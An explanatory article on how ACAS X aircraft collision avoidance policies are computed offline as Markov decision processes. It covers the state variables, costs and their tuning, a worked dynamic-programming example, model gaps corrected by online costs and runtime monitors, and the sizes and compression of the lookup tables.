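# Safety-critical decision policies computed offline from Markov decision processes, and how gaps in the model are corrected in operation

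## Background: from hand-written rules to computed decisions

Some safety-critical systems look up their decisions in a table computed during development. Engineers write a probabilistic model of the situations the system will meet, and a computer finds the best action for each of them. The method uses the Markov decision process, a framework that dates from the 1950s, but researchers applied it to aircraft collision avoidance only around 2010. Their work led to the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). Large aircraft worldwide carry its predecessor, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which uses rules that engineers wrote by hand.

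### The last minute before a collision

Planning keeps most aircraft apart, for example by having eastbound and westbound flights cruise at different altitudes. Air traffic controllers, or pilots keeping a lookout, deal with most of the remaining conflicts. Collision avoidance systems are the last layer. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes them as most active in the final minute before an impending collision. In that minute, the system on one aircraft (the own aircraft) must determine whether another (the intruder) will come too close. If so, it gives the pilot a resolution advisory, an instruction to fly at a given vertical rate or, in some newer systems, to make a given turn.

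TCAS has only rough information about nearby aircraft. It sends a radio query once a second, and their transponders reply, usually with the aircraft's altitude. TCAS calculates the distance from the delay of the reply and measures the bearing with a directional antenna. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) explains that the bearing is generally too inaccurate to show whether a left or right turn would help, which is why TCAS advises only climbs and descents.

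Pilots add more uncertainty. The TCAS logic for climb advisories is based on the assumption that the pilot will begin the manoeuvre within five seconds and reach 1,500 ft/min. Kuchar and Drumm compared this assumption with radar records from the Boston area between June 2005 and January 2006. Only 13% of the responses met it. In 63% of cases the pilots moved in the right direction but less promptly or less steeply, and in 24% they moved the opposite way, which the logic had excluded. Some of those pilots had probably seen the intruder and decided they could ignore the advisory, so 24% is not an error rate.

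Needless alarms also create risks, so designers cannot make the system safer simply by having it alert sooner. Over the same months, the Boston radar recorded 1,725 resolution advisories, about one for every 116 flight hours. Kuchar and Drumm attribute the high rate partly to aircraft that were passing each other safely while their pilots kept separation by eye. An alarm interrupts the crew at a busy moment and can send the aircraft towards a third aircraft, and pilots who see too many alarms may stop trusting the system.

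Collisions are too rare to be a useful measure of safety, so researchers count near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten NMACs would be an actual collision. The standard safety measure is the risk ratio, which is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 1 means that the system makes no difference, and lower is better. Earlier simulation work estimated that TCAS reduces collision risk by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carries it, and about 62 when both carry it and both crews respond. Those factors correspond to risk ratios of roughly 0.13 and 0.016.

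A system can have a low risk ratio even if its advisories cause some NMACs, as long as it prevents many more. The ratio also doesn't measure how often the system alerts, so evaluations have to report the alert rate as well.

### How TCAS decides

TCAS assumes that both aircraft will keep flying in a straight line at their present speed, and estimates the time to their closest approach. In the simplest case, it divides the distance between them by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. Two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots are 30 seconds from closest approach. If both the time and the projected separation are small enough, TCAS issues a resolution advisory to the pilot between 15 and 35 seconds before the predicted collision, depending on altitude. A milder traffic advisory usually comes first and prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft.

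To choose the advisory, the logic first projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each with a five-second delay for the pilot to respond and then an acceleration of a quarter of g. In general, TCAS picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance, with a strong bias against making the two aircraft cross in altitude. It then selects the weakest advisory in that direction that still leaves enough separation. Kuchar and Drumm give the example of an aircraft that is descending at 1,000 ft/min and needs 400 ft of separation from an intruder below. Slowing the descent to 500 ft/min is sufficient, so TCAS issues that advisory. If the intruder were 100 ft higher, the advisory would be "don't descend", and if it were 200 ft higher, the advisory would be "climb".

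The full TCAS logic is more complicated than the outline. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes it in detail, including how it estimates the time to closest approach. Dividing distance by closing speed works badly when two aircraft converge slowly, because the intruder can drift very close while the computed time is still long. TCAS therefore computes a second, shorter time, roughly the time until the intruder enters a safety buffer around the own aircraft. The aircraft might lose horizontal separation in the period between the two times, known as the critical interval. Both times are misleading if the intruder is not on a direct collision course, so the logic also needs a cap on the interval.

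When engineers later tried to correct a fault in this part of the logic, the correction had unexpected effects elsewhere. By then, according to the same report, the reasons behind some of the rules had been forgotten. Katz and colleagues similarly write that the effect of a parameter change on collision risk and alert rate is so hard to predict that even small revisions need extensive analysis before approval.

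Many of these rules compensate for planning around a single predicted future. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, compare this approach with two others. A system can guard against the worst manoeuvre the intruder might make, but then it alerts too often, because many harmless aircraft could in principle turn towards it. It can also weigh every possible future by its probability, which accounts for unlikely but dangerous manoeuvres without treating them as certain. This takes much more computation, which is a serious objection for a system that must decide every second.

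### Decisions computed from a model

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of repeated decisions in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and action. For example, a driver is heading home with little fuel and two petrol stations still to pass. The state is the fuel level and the position on the road, and the actions are to stop or to drive on. Stopping adds 10 minutes to the trip, and running out of fuel adds 180.

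Suppose a fuel stop takes 10 minutes and running dry causes a delay of 180 minutes. If passing the last station with a low tank brings a 2% chance of running dry, the expected delay is 3.6 minutes, so the driver should carry on. If the tank is nearly empty, the chance is 30% and the expected delay is 54 minutes, so the driver should stop. These results can be used to make the choice at the earlier station. Say the tank is low there, with an 80% chance of still being low at the last station and a 20% chance of being nearly empty. The expected delay from driving on is 0.8 × 3.6 + 0.2 × 10, or about 4.9 minutes, compared with 10 for stopping at once, so the driver should carry on.

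The 4.9 minutes are an expected cost, which is the average total of future costs after taking an action now and acting optimally afterwards. The nearly empty tank counts as 10 minutes in this average, not 54, because a driver who acts optimally will stop. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "stop only when nearly empty". Computing expected costs backwards from the end of the journey, as here, is called dynamic programming.

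The condition in the definition of an MDP is hard to meet because the state must include everything that affects what happens next. If the tank leaks, fuel level and position are no longer enough, and the computed decision will be to drive on when the driver should stop.

In collision avoidance, the state describes the relative position and motion of the two aircraft and the advisory now in force. The actions are the available advisories and "clear of conflict", which means no advisory. An NMAC carries a large penalty and an advisory a small one. The 2010 report by Kochenderfer and colleagues uses the simplest version of this trade-off, with a penalty of 1 for a conflict and λ for an alert. If λ is 0.01 and there is only one chance to alert, alerting is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a conflict by more than one percentage point. Earlier TCAS studies had measured safety and alarms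 separately, with no common scale for weighing one against the other.

Almost all the computation happens offline, during development. The computer calculates the expected cost of every action in each state on a grid and stores these values in the logic table. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reported that this took about 10 minutes on a single thread of a desktop computer.

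During flight, the system takes new measurements every second and estimates which states the aircraft may be in and how probable each one is. It then averages the stored costs over those states and selects the action with the lowest average cost. The 2011 implementation made each decision in less than a millisecond. The table already accounts for uncertainty about what the aircraft will do next, so the lookup only has to account for uncertainty about where they are now.

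With this approach, engineers debate the model and the costs instead of the rules. When the airspace changes, they can revise the model and compute a new table, which manufacturers can load without rewriting their code. But engineers may be unable to interpret a table of numbers well enough to object to it, as they could with a rule. The 2010 report raised this as a problem for certification and concluded that the safety community would need reasons to trust the method that generates the logic, in addition to the usual simulations and flight tests.

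### From two reports to a family of systems

Both reports came from Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funded them. The 2010 report demonstrated the idea on a deliberately small problem, in which a single intruder without a collision avoidance system approached in essentially two dimensions. The own aircraft could issue a single advisory, to climb or to descend, and could not change it. The pilot always responded after exactly five seconds.

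A year later Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos had relaxed most of these assumptions. Their logic could strengthen or reverse an advisory, and the model covered three dimensions, noisy sensors and pilots with variable reactions. They also added methods for coordinating with a second equipped aircraft and handling several intruders at once. The FAA then assembled a team of organisations to develop the research into ACAS X.

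ACAS X became a family because aircraft differ in what they can sense and how they can manoeuvre:

- ACAS Xa is for large commercial aircraft. It replaces TCAS and selects from the same climb and descent advisories. An extension, ACAS Xo, adds modes that prevent unwanted alerts during parallel runway operations or while pilots keep apart by eye.
- ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft. Many of them cannot climb like an airliner, so it uses lower vertical rates and makes up for this with turn advisories.
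- ACAS sXu is for small unmanned aircraft and also advises both turns and vertical manoeuvres.
- ACAS Xr is for helicopters and other rotorcraft.

Standards for the variants are at different stages. EUROCAE, which writes specifications for aviation equipment in Europe, published its *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality* in 2018 and the first volume of its Xu standard in 2020. The standard for the rotorcraft variant was still a draft in March 2026, when EUROCAE (2026) opened it for comment.

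Few systems of this kind are so well documented in public. The Lincoln Laboratory reports set out the models, costs and simulation results in enough detail for outsiders to examine the reasoning. European Union regulators also accept ACAS Xa as an alternative to the current version of TCAS on large turbine-powered aeroplanes (European Union, 2025). Much of the literature comes from the system's designers, some of whom helped write the 2025 overview, so their comparisons with TCAS call for some caution.

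Acceptance did not require a perfect model. A model gap is any difference between the model used to compute the table and the situation in which the system operates. Engineers can deal with a gap by changing the offline model, for instance by replacing a fixed five-second pilot delay with a range of delays and their probabilities, and then recomputing the table. They can also leave the table unchanged and have the system add an online cost to an action's table value during operation. Katz and colleagues note that ACAS X uses such costs to discourage descend advisories close to the ground.

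The remaining place is a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether the system is working as expected and its assumptions still hold, and triggers a response if not. European researchers proposed such a check for TCAS after a 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany. As Kuchar and Drumm describe it, the logic would compare the aircraft's recent vertical motion with the advisory. If the two did not match, the logic would stop assuming that the pilot was following the advisory and base its projection on the aircraft's actual vertical rate.

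## Building the model: states, actions, probabilities and costs

To build an MDP, engineers have to choose the states, the actions, the probability of each next state and the costs. Lincoln Laboratory published these choices in detail for two versions of ACAS X. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos described one in their 2011 report, and *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) describes a larger one. Both versions advise only on climbing and descending.

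### Five variables for an encounter

Both models describe the situation with the same five variables:

- the intruder's altitude relative to the own aircraft
- the own aircraft's vertical rate
- the intruder's vertical rate
- the time until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation
- the advisory state, which records the advisory in force and how soon the pilot will respond to it

The fourth variable, the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, replaces the details of their horizontal motion. Two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots have as much time to climb or descend as two that are 2.5 miles apart and closing at 300 knots, so the model treats both cases alike. In the model, this time falls by exactly one second per second, and a separate calculation accounts for uncertainty in the real horizontal motion. Katz and colleagues describe the reverse arrangement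 for the variants that advise turns, in which five variables cover horizontal position and motion, and a single number gives the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

The model includes the advisory state to satisfy the Markov condition. Suppose the system told the pilot to descend three seconds ago, and the pilot takes five seconds to react. The aircraft is still level, as it would be without an advisory, but in two seconds it will start to descend. The altitudes and vertical rates alone are not enough to distinguish the two situations. In the 2011 model, a first advisory therefore starts a countdown from 4 to 0, and the pilot begins the manoeuvre at 0. The two possible first advisories need five countdown values each, the four later ones need three each, and "clear of conflict" needs one, which makes 23 values.

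### Which advisory may follow which

The 2011 model had only climb and descend advisories, at 1,500 or 2,500 ft/min. The 2013 model added milder ones, such as "do not climb". The table gives the 2013 model's rules for the descending half of the advisories, and the climbing half mirrors them.

| Advisory | What the pilot must do | What it may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | Nothing | Any advisory |
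| Do not climb | Stay level or descend | Clear of conflict, or any advisory to descend |
| Maintain descent | Descend at least as fast as now | Clear of conflict, "do not descend", or a climb at 1,500 or 2,500 ft/min |
| Descend (first advisory) | Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Clear of conflict only |
| Descend (later advisory) | Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | "Do not climb", "do not descend", or any advisory to climb |
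| Increase descent | Descend at 2,500 ft/min or more | "Maintain descent", or either advisory to descend at 1,500 ft/min |

The two advisories to descend at 1,500 ft/min look the same in the cockpit, but the model predicts a different pilot response to each. For a first advisory, it uses the same values as TCAS, a delay of five seconds and an acceleration of a quarter of g. For a later one, the pilot is already alert, so the delay is three seconds and the acceleration is a third of g. The model therefore has 11 actions but only nine different displays.

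The rules for changing an advisory follow those of TCAS. An advisory can be strengthened to a higher rate in the same direction, weakened to a lower rate, or reversed. A climb advisory can be followed directly by a descend advisory, but the system must command 1,500 ft/min before it can command 2,500 ft/min.

### How quickly the grid grows

Dynamic programming needs a finite list of states, so the engineers chose a set of values for each variable. Every combination of those values is one state.

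| Variable | 2011 grid | 2013 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | 21 values, ±1,000 ft | 31 values, ±4,000 ft |
| Own vertical rate | 21 values, ±2,500 ft/min | 25 values, ±10,000 ft/min |
| Intruder's vertical rate | 21 values, ±2,500 ft/min | 25 values, ±10,000 ft/min |
| Time to loss of horizontal separation | 41 values, 0 to 40 s | 41 values, 0 to 40 s |
| Advisory state | 23 values | 19 values |
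| All combinations | 8,733,123 | 15,093,125 |

The 2013 grid covers a much wider range of encounters, but its points are farther apart. The average gap between altitude values grew from 100 ft to about 267 ft, which is more than the vertical distance that defines an NMAC. Asmar and Kochenderfer considered this spacing acceptable based on earlier studies.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos suggested a sixth variable, height above the ground, so that the table could penalise descents at low altitude. With 25 values for height, the 2013 grid would grow from 15,093,125 states to about 377 million. The 2011 table took up 263 MB, and the same extension would have brought it to about 6.6 GB. A seventh variable with 25 values would multiply the total by 25 again. To avoid this growth, ACAS X discourages low descents with an online cost instead of a sixth variable. Extra actions enlarge the table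 much less, because each one adds at most one stored number per state.

### How the model moves the aircraft

The transition model gives the probability of each next state. Every second, each aircraft receives a random vertical acceleration from a zero-mean Gaussian distribution, so upward and downward accelerations are equally likely, and small ones are more likely than large ones. The 2011 model used a standard deviation of 3 ft/s², which means about two thirds of the accelerations are smaller than that. Once the pilot starts to follow an advisory, the own aircraft accelerates exactly as the advisory specifies until it reaches the required vertical rate, and then the random accelerations resume. Later versions also made the pilot's delay random.

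Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos assumed the standard deviation but noted that engineers could estimate it from radar data. When they raised it, the table became more cautious, alerting more often and allowing fewer NMACs.

A computer cannot work through infinitely many accelerations, so the model replaces them with five weighted samples. In one sample, with a weight of 1/3, neither aircraft accelerates. In each of the other four, with a weight of 1/6, one aircraft accelerates up or down at 3 ft/s² while the other does not accelerate.

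The resulting state usually falls between grid points. For example, in the sample where an intruder in level flight accelerates upwards, it is climbing at 3 ft/s, or 180 ft/min, after one second. This falls between the 2011 grid's values of 0 and 250 ft/min, so the model splits the probability between them according to distance. Since 180 is 72% of the way from 0 to 250, 250 receives 0.72 and 0 receives 0.28, which keeps the average at 180. The sample has a weight of 1/6, so it adds 0.12 to the probability that the intruder will be climbing at 250 ft/min and about 0.05 to the probability that it will be level.

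The model splits relative altitude and the own aircraft's vertical rate in the same way. With three variables, the new state lies inside a box with eight corners, and each corner receives a share of the probability. The remaining two variables always land exactly on a grid value. Five samples with eight corners each give at most 40 next states for each state and action. The splitting preserves averages but adds some spread that real aircraft do not have.

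### What the costs mean

Asmar and Kochenderfer list 17 costs. The table shows the main ones and, for each, how many events cost as much as one NMAC.

| Event | Cost | Events equal to one NMAC |
|---|---|---|
| NMAC | 1 | 1 |
| Strengthening | 0.009 | 111 |
| Reversal | 0.008 | 125 |
| Alert | 0.0025 | 400 |
| Weakening | 0.001 | 1,000 |

Only the ratios between the costs matter, since doubling every cost would leave the decisions unchanged. If no other costs are involved, an alert has to lower the probability of an NMAC by more than 0.25 percentage points, and a reversal by more than 0.8 points. Suppose a climb advisory is in force and the probability of an NMAC is 3%. The system should reverse the advisory if that would lower the probability to 2%, but not if it would lower it only to 2.5%.

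In the 2013 offline model, a strengthening has a higher cost (0.009) than a reversal (0.008), which seems odd because a reversal is more confusing for the pilot. In 2011 the order was the opposite, with 0.009 for a strengthening and 0.01 for a reversal. But the 2013 system also adds online costs of 0.05 for a reversal and 0.025 for a strengthening when an advisory changes within ten seconds. The totals in that period are 0.058 and 0.034, so a reversal again has the higher cost. The offline costs alone are therefore a poor guide to how bad the designers thought each event was.

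Some of the other costs work like rules. A forbidden change of advisory costs 1, as much as an NMAC, and so does an instruction to maintain a vertical rate below 1,500 ft/min. Telling a pilot to change vertical rate costs an extra 0.01 if the intruder is more than 500 ft above or below, and 0.03 if it is more than 1,000 ft away. Mild advisories and "clear of conflict" have tiny negative costs, or rewards, which make the system more likely to stop alerting once the danger has passed.

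These costs can depend only on the present state and action. For example, the state doesn't record how long ago an advisory ended, so the table cannot penalise a new advisory that comes too soon after the last one. The engineers would need another state variable or an online cost to do that.

### Fifteen months of tuning

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos wrote that they had chosen their first costs "somewhat arbitrarily". They set the cost of an alert at 0.01 in their two-dimensional model and 0.001 in their three-dimensional one, so a near mid-air collision (NMAC) counted as much as 100 alerts in the first model and 1,000 in the second.

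*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes the more systematic work that followed, which produced nine versions of the logic in 15 months. The team tested each version on millions of simulated encounters and more than 100,000 recorded ones from busy airspace around US airports. It compared the results with TCAS on safety, disruption to normal traffic and how acceptable the advisories would be to pilots. Experts then ranked the shortcomings, and the tuning team looked for the costs that influenced these shortcomings.

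The first version reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it issued ten reversals in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the cost of a reversal and made the cost of any second reversal infinite. The first three versions also alerted less often than TCAS overall but ordered more climbs and descents. To correct this, the team raised the cost of alerting and added a cost that grew with the difference between the advised vertical rate and the current one.

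The ninth version had a risk ratio of 0.0148, compared with 0.036 for TCAS. It issued 28% fewer disruptive advisories and fewer than half as many reversals. It issued 6% more strengthenings, because the new logic tends to start with a mild advisory and strengthen it if necessary, while TCAS often starts with a strong one and weakens it later.

The comparison of alerts is less reliable than the comparison of safety. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that the recorded encounters were ones in which TCAS had alerted. The recordings could therefore show which alerts ACAS X would remove, but not which it would add. The team also used the same recordings both to tune the logic and to measure the improvement.

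### Letting a computer search for the costs

Adjusting the costs by hand is slow, and an automatic search takes a lot of computing time. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software* (Lepird, 2015) reports that testing a single set of costs took about 20 minutes on 512 computing nodes. At that rate, a search of 5,000 sets would take more than two months.

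Lepird used a surrogate model, a statistical approximation of the simulator that runs very quickly. The computer fits the surrogate to the results so far and uses it to predict a score for any untested set of costs, along with the uncertainty of the prediction. It then chooses the set with the greatest expected improvement over the best one found so far, which may be a set whose predicted score is good or one whose score is very uncertain. It runs the real simulation for that set, adds the result to the data and repeats the process.

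The search needs a single score for each design, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each measure of performance. Experts find it hard to state these weights, but they can usually say which of two designs they prefer. Lepird's algorithm infers the weights that best explain their choices, and allows for some inconsistent answers.

In the main application, Lepird tuned eight costs against 12 measures of performance, starting with weights based on intuition. After several weeks of searching, he showed five of the best designs to the FAA, the European air traffic research programme SESAR, possible manufacturers and pilot associations. Their preferences changed the weights considerably, raising that of measure 12 from 0.05 to 0.232 and lowering that of measure 9 from 0.17 to 0.037. The stakeholders had asked for lower values of measures 3, 4 and 12. In the next round of designs, the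 average values of measures 3 and 4 fell by 6% and 8%, but that of measure 12 fell by only 3%.

A smaller trial used two measures, the NMAC rate and the rate of nuisance alerts. The intuitive weights were 99% and 1%, but after an expert had compared designs, the algorithm arrived at 51% and 49%. The difference shows how far an engineer's first guess can be from the preferences the algorithm infers from actual choices. The weights apply to scores that Lepird had scaled against a target for each measure, so they do not imply that a near collision is no worse than a needless alarm.

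### Value judgements in the costs

No measurement can establish how many needless alarms are worth accepting to prevent one NMAC. The costs are value judgements expressed as numbers, and their precision may make them look like technical facts.

The developers use a safety curve to choose the cost of an alert. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos varied this cost from 0 to 1 while keeping the other costs fixed, ran 100,000 simulations for each point, and plotted the probability of avoiding a near mid-air collision (NMAC) against the probability of an alert. With such a curve, decision-makers do not need to judge a cost such as 0.0025 directly. They can set the level of safety they require and choose the cost that achieves it with the fewest alerts, or set a limit on alerts and choose the safest logic within it.

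Two versions of the 2011 logic that differed only in the cost of an alert show the trade-off between alerts and NMACs. In simulated close encounters, the version with a cost of 0.01 alerted in 96% of cases and had an NMAC in 0.03%. With a cost of 0.1, alerts fell to 83% and NMACs rose to 0.29%. TCAS alerted in 93% of the same encounters and had an NMAC in 1.13%. The second version had fewer alerts and fewer NMACs than TCAS, so it is better however the two are weighted, but the choice between the two new versions depends on that weighting.

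The curve shows the consequences of that choice, but for only one cost and two results. The 2013 model has 17 costs, and Lepird's search had 12 measures to balance. People outside the project can examine the balance only if the developers publish it. Lepird published the weights and results but withheld the names of the 12 measures to avoid "putting our sponsor's [the FAA's] priorities on public trial". Readers therefore can't tell what measure 12, which gained the most weight, represents.

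## Computing the table by dynamic programming

Once the engineers have chosen the states, actions, probabilities and costs, the rest of the offline work is arithmetic. The computer starts at the moment the two aircraft lose horizontal separation, because their altitudes then determine whether there is an NMAC. It works backwards one second at a time until it has a cost for every action in every state.

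### The recursion

The same equation gives the costs at every step:

> Jₖ(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + sum over s′ of T(s, a, s′) × Jₖ₋₁(s′) ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- s is the present state, and s′ is a state that may follow it one second later.
- a is an action, such as "climb" or "clear of conflict".
- k is the number of seconds left.
- C(s, a) is the immediate cost of taking action a in state s, for example the cost of an alert.
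- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′.
- Jₖ(s) is the expected cost from state s with k seconds left, if the system acts optimally from then on.

The sum is the average cost of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. Adding the immediate cost gives the expected cost of one action, written Jₖ(s, a), and taking the minimum over actions gives the action with the lowest expected cost. With no time left there is nothing to decide, so J₀ is 1 for an NMAC and 0 for any other state.

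The logic table stores Jₖ(s, a). Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos's 2011 report prints its equation with a stray "min", which would give every action the same cost. Other papers on ACAS X use rewards instead of costs, so the best action there is the one with the highest value.

The states with k seconds left depend only on the states with k − 1 seconds left. The 2011 grid has 213,003 states at each time step. The computer finishes one of these layers before it starts the next, so it has to visit each of the 8.7 million states only once.

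### A worked example

The following encounter is a constructed example, far simpler than any real model. The intruder's altitude relative to the own aircraft, h, is a whole number. If h is 0 when time runs out, there is an NMAC, which has a cost of 1. Each second, h changes by −1, 0 or +1, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Because h is measured relative to the own aircraft, "climb" changes it by a further −1 and "descend" by a further +1. The pilot responds at once, and each second of alerting has a cost of 0.04.

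Suppose one second is left and h = 0. If the system waits, h stays at 0 with probability 1/2, so the expected cost is 0.5. If it advises a climb, h becomes −2, −1 or 0, and only 0, which has probability 1/4, is an NMAC. The expected cost is therefore 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29, and by symmetry a descent has the same expected cost. At h = −1, where the intruder is slightly below, waiting has an expected cost of 0.25. A climb reduces the probability of an NMAC to 0, leaving only the alert cost of 0.04.

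These results are the inputs for two seconds out. At h = 0, the options are:

- waiting: 1/2 × 0.29 + 1/4 × 0.04 + 1/4 × 0.04 = 0.165
- climbing: 0.04 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × 0.04 + 1/4 × 0.29 = 0.1325

The system should alert. But with three seconds left the order changes:

- waiting: 1/2 × 0.1325 + 1/4 × 0.05 + 1/4 × 0.05 = 0.09125
- climbing: 0.04 + 1/4 × 0.01 + 1/2 × 0.05 + 1/4 × 0.1325 = 0.100625

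At h = −1 with three seconds left, climbing has a lower expected cost (0.0575) than waiting (0.060625). The table shows the lowest expected cost and the best action for each state, with the last column rounded.

| h | 1 second left | 2 seconds left | 3 seconds left | 4 seconds left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0, wait | 0.01, wait | 0.0175, wait | 0.024, wait |
| +1 | 0.04, descend | 0.05, descend | 0.0575, descend | 0.056, wait |
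| 0 | 0.29, climb or descend | 0.1325, climb or descend | 0.09125, wait | 0.074, wait |
| −1 | 0.04, climb | 0.05, climb | 0.0575, climb | 0.056, wait |
| −2 | 0, wait | 0.01, wait | 0.0175, wait | 0.024, wait |

When climbing and descending are equally good under the model, the designers have to choose an order of preference. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos suggest breaking ties in favor of the less extreme advisory.

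Dynamic programming accounts for every possible sequence of actions and random changes without listing them. With three actions and three random changes, each second can unfold in nine ways, so 40 seconds allow about 10³⁸ sequences. Working backwards takes nine multiplications for each altitude and second, or fewer than 30,000 in total for a grid of 81 altitudes. Kochenderfer and colleagues put the number of possible trajectories in the real problem above the number of particles in the universe.

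### Why the system waits when the aircraft are level

The system alerts at h = −1 but not at h = 0, where the danger is greater, because an alert achieves more at h = −1. There, a climb lowers the expected future cost from 0.060625 to 0.0175, a reduction of about 0.043, which is slightly more than the alert's cost of 0.04. At h = 0, a climb lowers the expected future cost only from 0.09125 to 0.060625, a reduction of about 0.031, which is less than the alert's cost. In a quarter of cases the intruder climbs too, and the aircraft are still level a second later. If the system waits instead, there is an even chance that the intruder will move up or down by itself, making it clear which way to go.

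The full-size policy has the same feature. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos plotted the best action for two aircraft in level flight, with time to conflict on one axis and relative altitude on the other. The alerting states form a solid region with a notch at its long-time end, where the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude. In the notch, the system delays its advisory until it is clearer whether the intruder will end up above or below.

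Many earlier designs computed the probability of a conflict and alerted when it passed a threshold. A simple threshold cannot produce a notch. In the constructed example, three seconds out and with no advisory, the probability of an NMAC is 31% from h = 0 and 23% from h = ±1, so any threshold low enough to trigger an alert at ±1 would also trigger one at 0. Dynamic programming can recommend waiting because it evaluates waiting by accounting for the good decisions the system can still make later.

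A simulated encounter in the 2011 report shows the risk of committing to an advisory early. Four seconds into the encounter, TCAS advised a climb, when the own aircraft was 324 ft above the intruder. The intruder was also climbing, and ten seconds later the gap had shrunk to 141 ft, so TCAS reversed the advisory. The aircraft passed 94 ft apart vertically, which is an NMAC. The computed logic issued no advisory until 15 seconds into the encounter, when it advised a descent, which had an expected cost of 0.012, compared with 0.013 for no advisory and 0.020 for a climb. It later strengthened the descent, and the aircraft passed 396 ft apart. The designers chose this encounter as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often waiting helps.

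The policy has other features that a person might not think to write down as rules. If the own aircraft is already climbing at 1,500 ft/min and little time is left, the system may advise a climb even though the intruder is above. The aircraft no longer has time to stop climbing and pass below, so its best chance is to pass above.

### Silence in the last seconds

In the first version of the 2011 logic, the system issues no new advisory during the last five seconds, even if the aircraft are about to collide. In the model, the pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, so an advisory at that point could not change the outcome and would only add the penalty for alerting.

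The constructed example has no such gap in alerts because its pilot responds at once. If the pilot took more than a second to respond, alerting at h = 0 with one second left would have a cost of 0.54, compared with 0.5 for waiting, so the system would not alert.

In their 2025 overview, Katz and colleagues explain that neither a climb nor a descent is enough to avoid the collision in the same region. That is true in the model, which assumes that pilots always take five seconds to respond. This assumption is a gap in the model because some real pilots respond sooner. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos expected the system to keep alerting closer to the conflict if the model allowed for some quick responses.

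### Why the table stores the cost of every action

The table stores the cost of every action in each state because the aircraft are rarely exactly on a grid point. The system has to average the entries at nearby points, and it cannot average actions such as "wait" and "climb". Storing only the best action would make the table much smaller, with one entry per state instead of one for each action in each state.

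When a state falls between table entries, the system can average their costs. Three seconds out in the constructed example, the best action is to wait at h = 0 and to climb at h = −1. Halfway between them, the averaged cost is 0.0759 for waiting and 0.0791 for climbing, so the system should wait. The two costs are equal at h = −0.75, and below that the system should climb. A table that stored only the best actions would not show where to switch between the two points.

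*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) explains that ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft, uses the nearest grid point in its horizontal tables instead of this kind of averaging. The system still needs the table's costs so that it can weigh the states the aircraft may be in when the sensors are noisy, combine the threats from several intruders, and add online costs.

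In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) discarded the costs and stored only the best advisory for each state, using a diagram of yes-or-no questions that merges identical branches. This shrank each of the five horizontal tables from 944 MB to less than 3 MB without changing the advice at any grid point. But the compressed version can handle only one intruder at a time, because the system needs the costs to compare intruders. The researchers estimate that restoring the lowest cost would take about 15 extra bits and make the diagrams substantially larger.

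### Computing times and table sizes

The 2011 table took less than a minute to compute on a single 3 GHz processor core. The rules about which advisory may follow another permit about four of the seven actions in each state. The developers stored values only for those actions at each grid point, using eight bytes per value, which made the table 263 MB. Storing all seven would have taken about 466 MB.

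Tables for turns are much larger because horizontal geometry needs more variables. For the horizontal logic of ACAS Xu, Boniol and colleagues list 41 values for the distance to the intruder, 39 for each of two angles, 12 for each aircraft's speed and 10 for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. These combine into nearly 90 million states. Each of the five possible previous advisories has its own table of this size.

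| Table | States | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical logic, 2011 | 8.7 million | 263 MB |
| Vertical logic, 2012 | up to 10 million | about 300 MB |
| ACAS Xu horizontal logic, as of 2018 | 120 million | over 2 GB |
| ACAS Xu horizontal logic, as of 2026 | 449 million | 4.7 GB |

Stroeve and Kroon (2025) report in *Including intent in detect-and-avoid systems for remotely piloted aircraft systems* that the ACAS Xu tables take up roughly 5 GB in total. The horizontal tables account for most of this.

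These figures are for tables that the developers had already reduced. According to Julian and colleagues, dynamic programming originally produced hundreds of gigabytes for the horizontal logic. The developers then made the table 180 times smaller by removing grid points where the costs change smoothly. For an early version of ACAS Xa, the variant for large commercial aircraft, they found that two bytes per value worked about as well as a longer format. They also saved space by exploiting the many states with identical costs.

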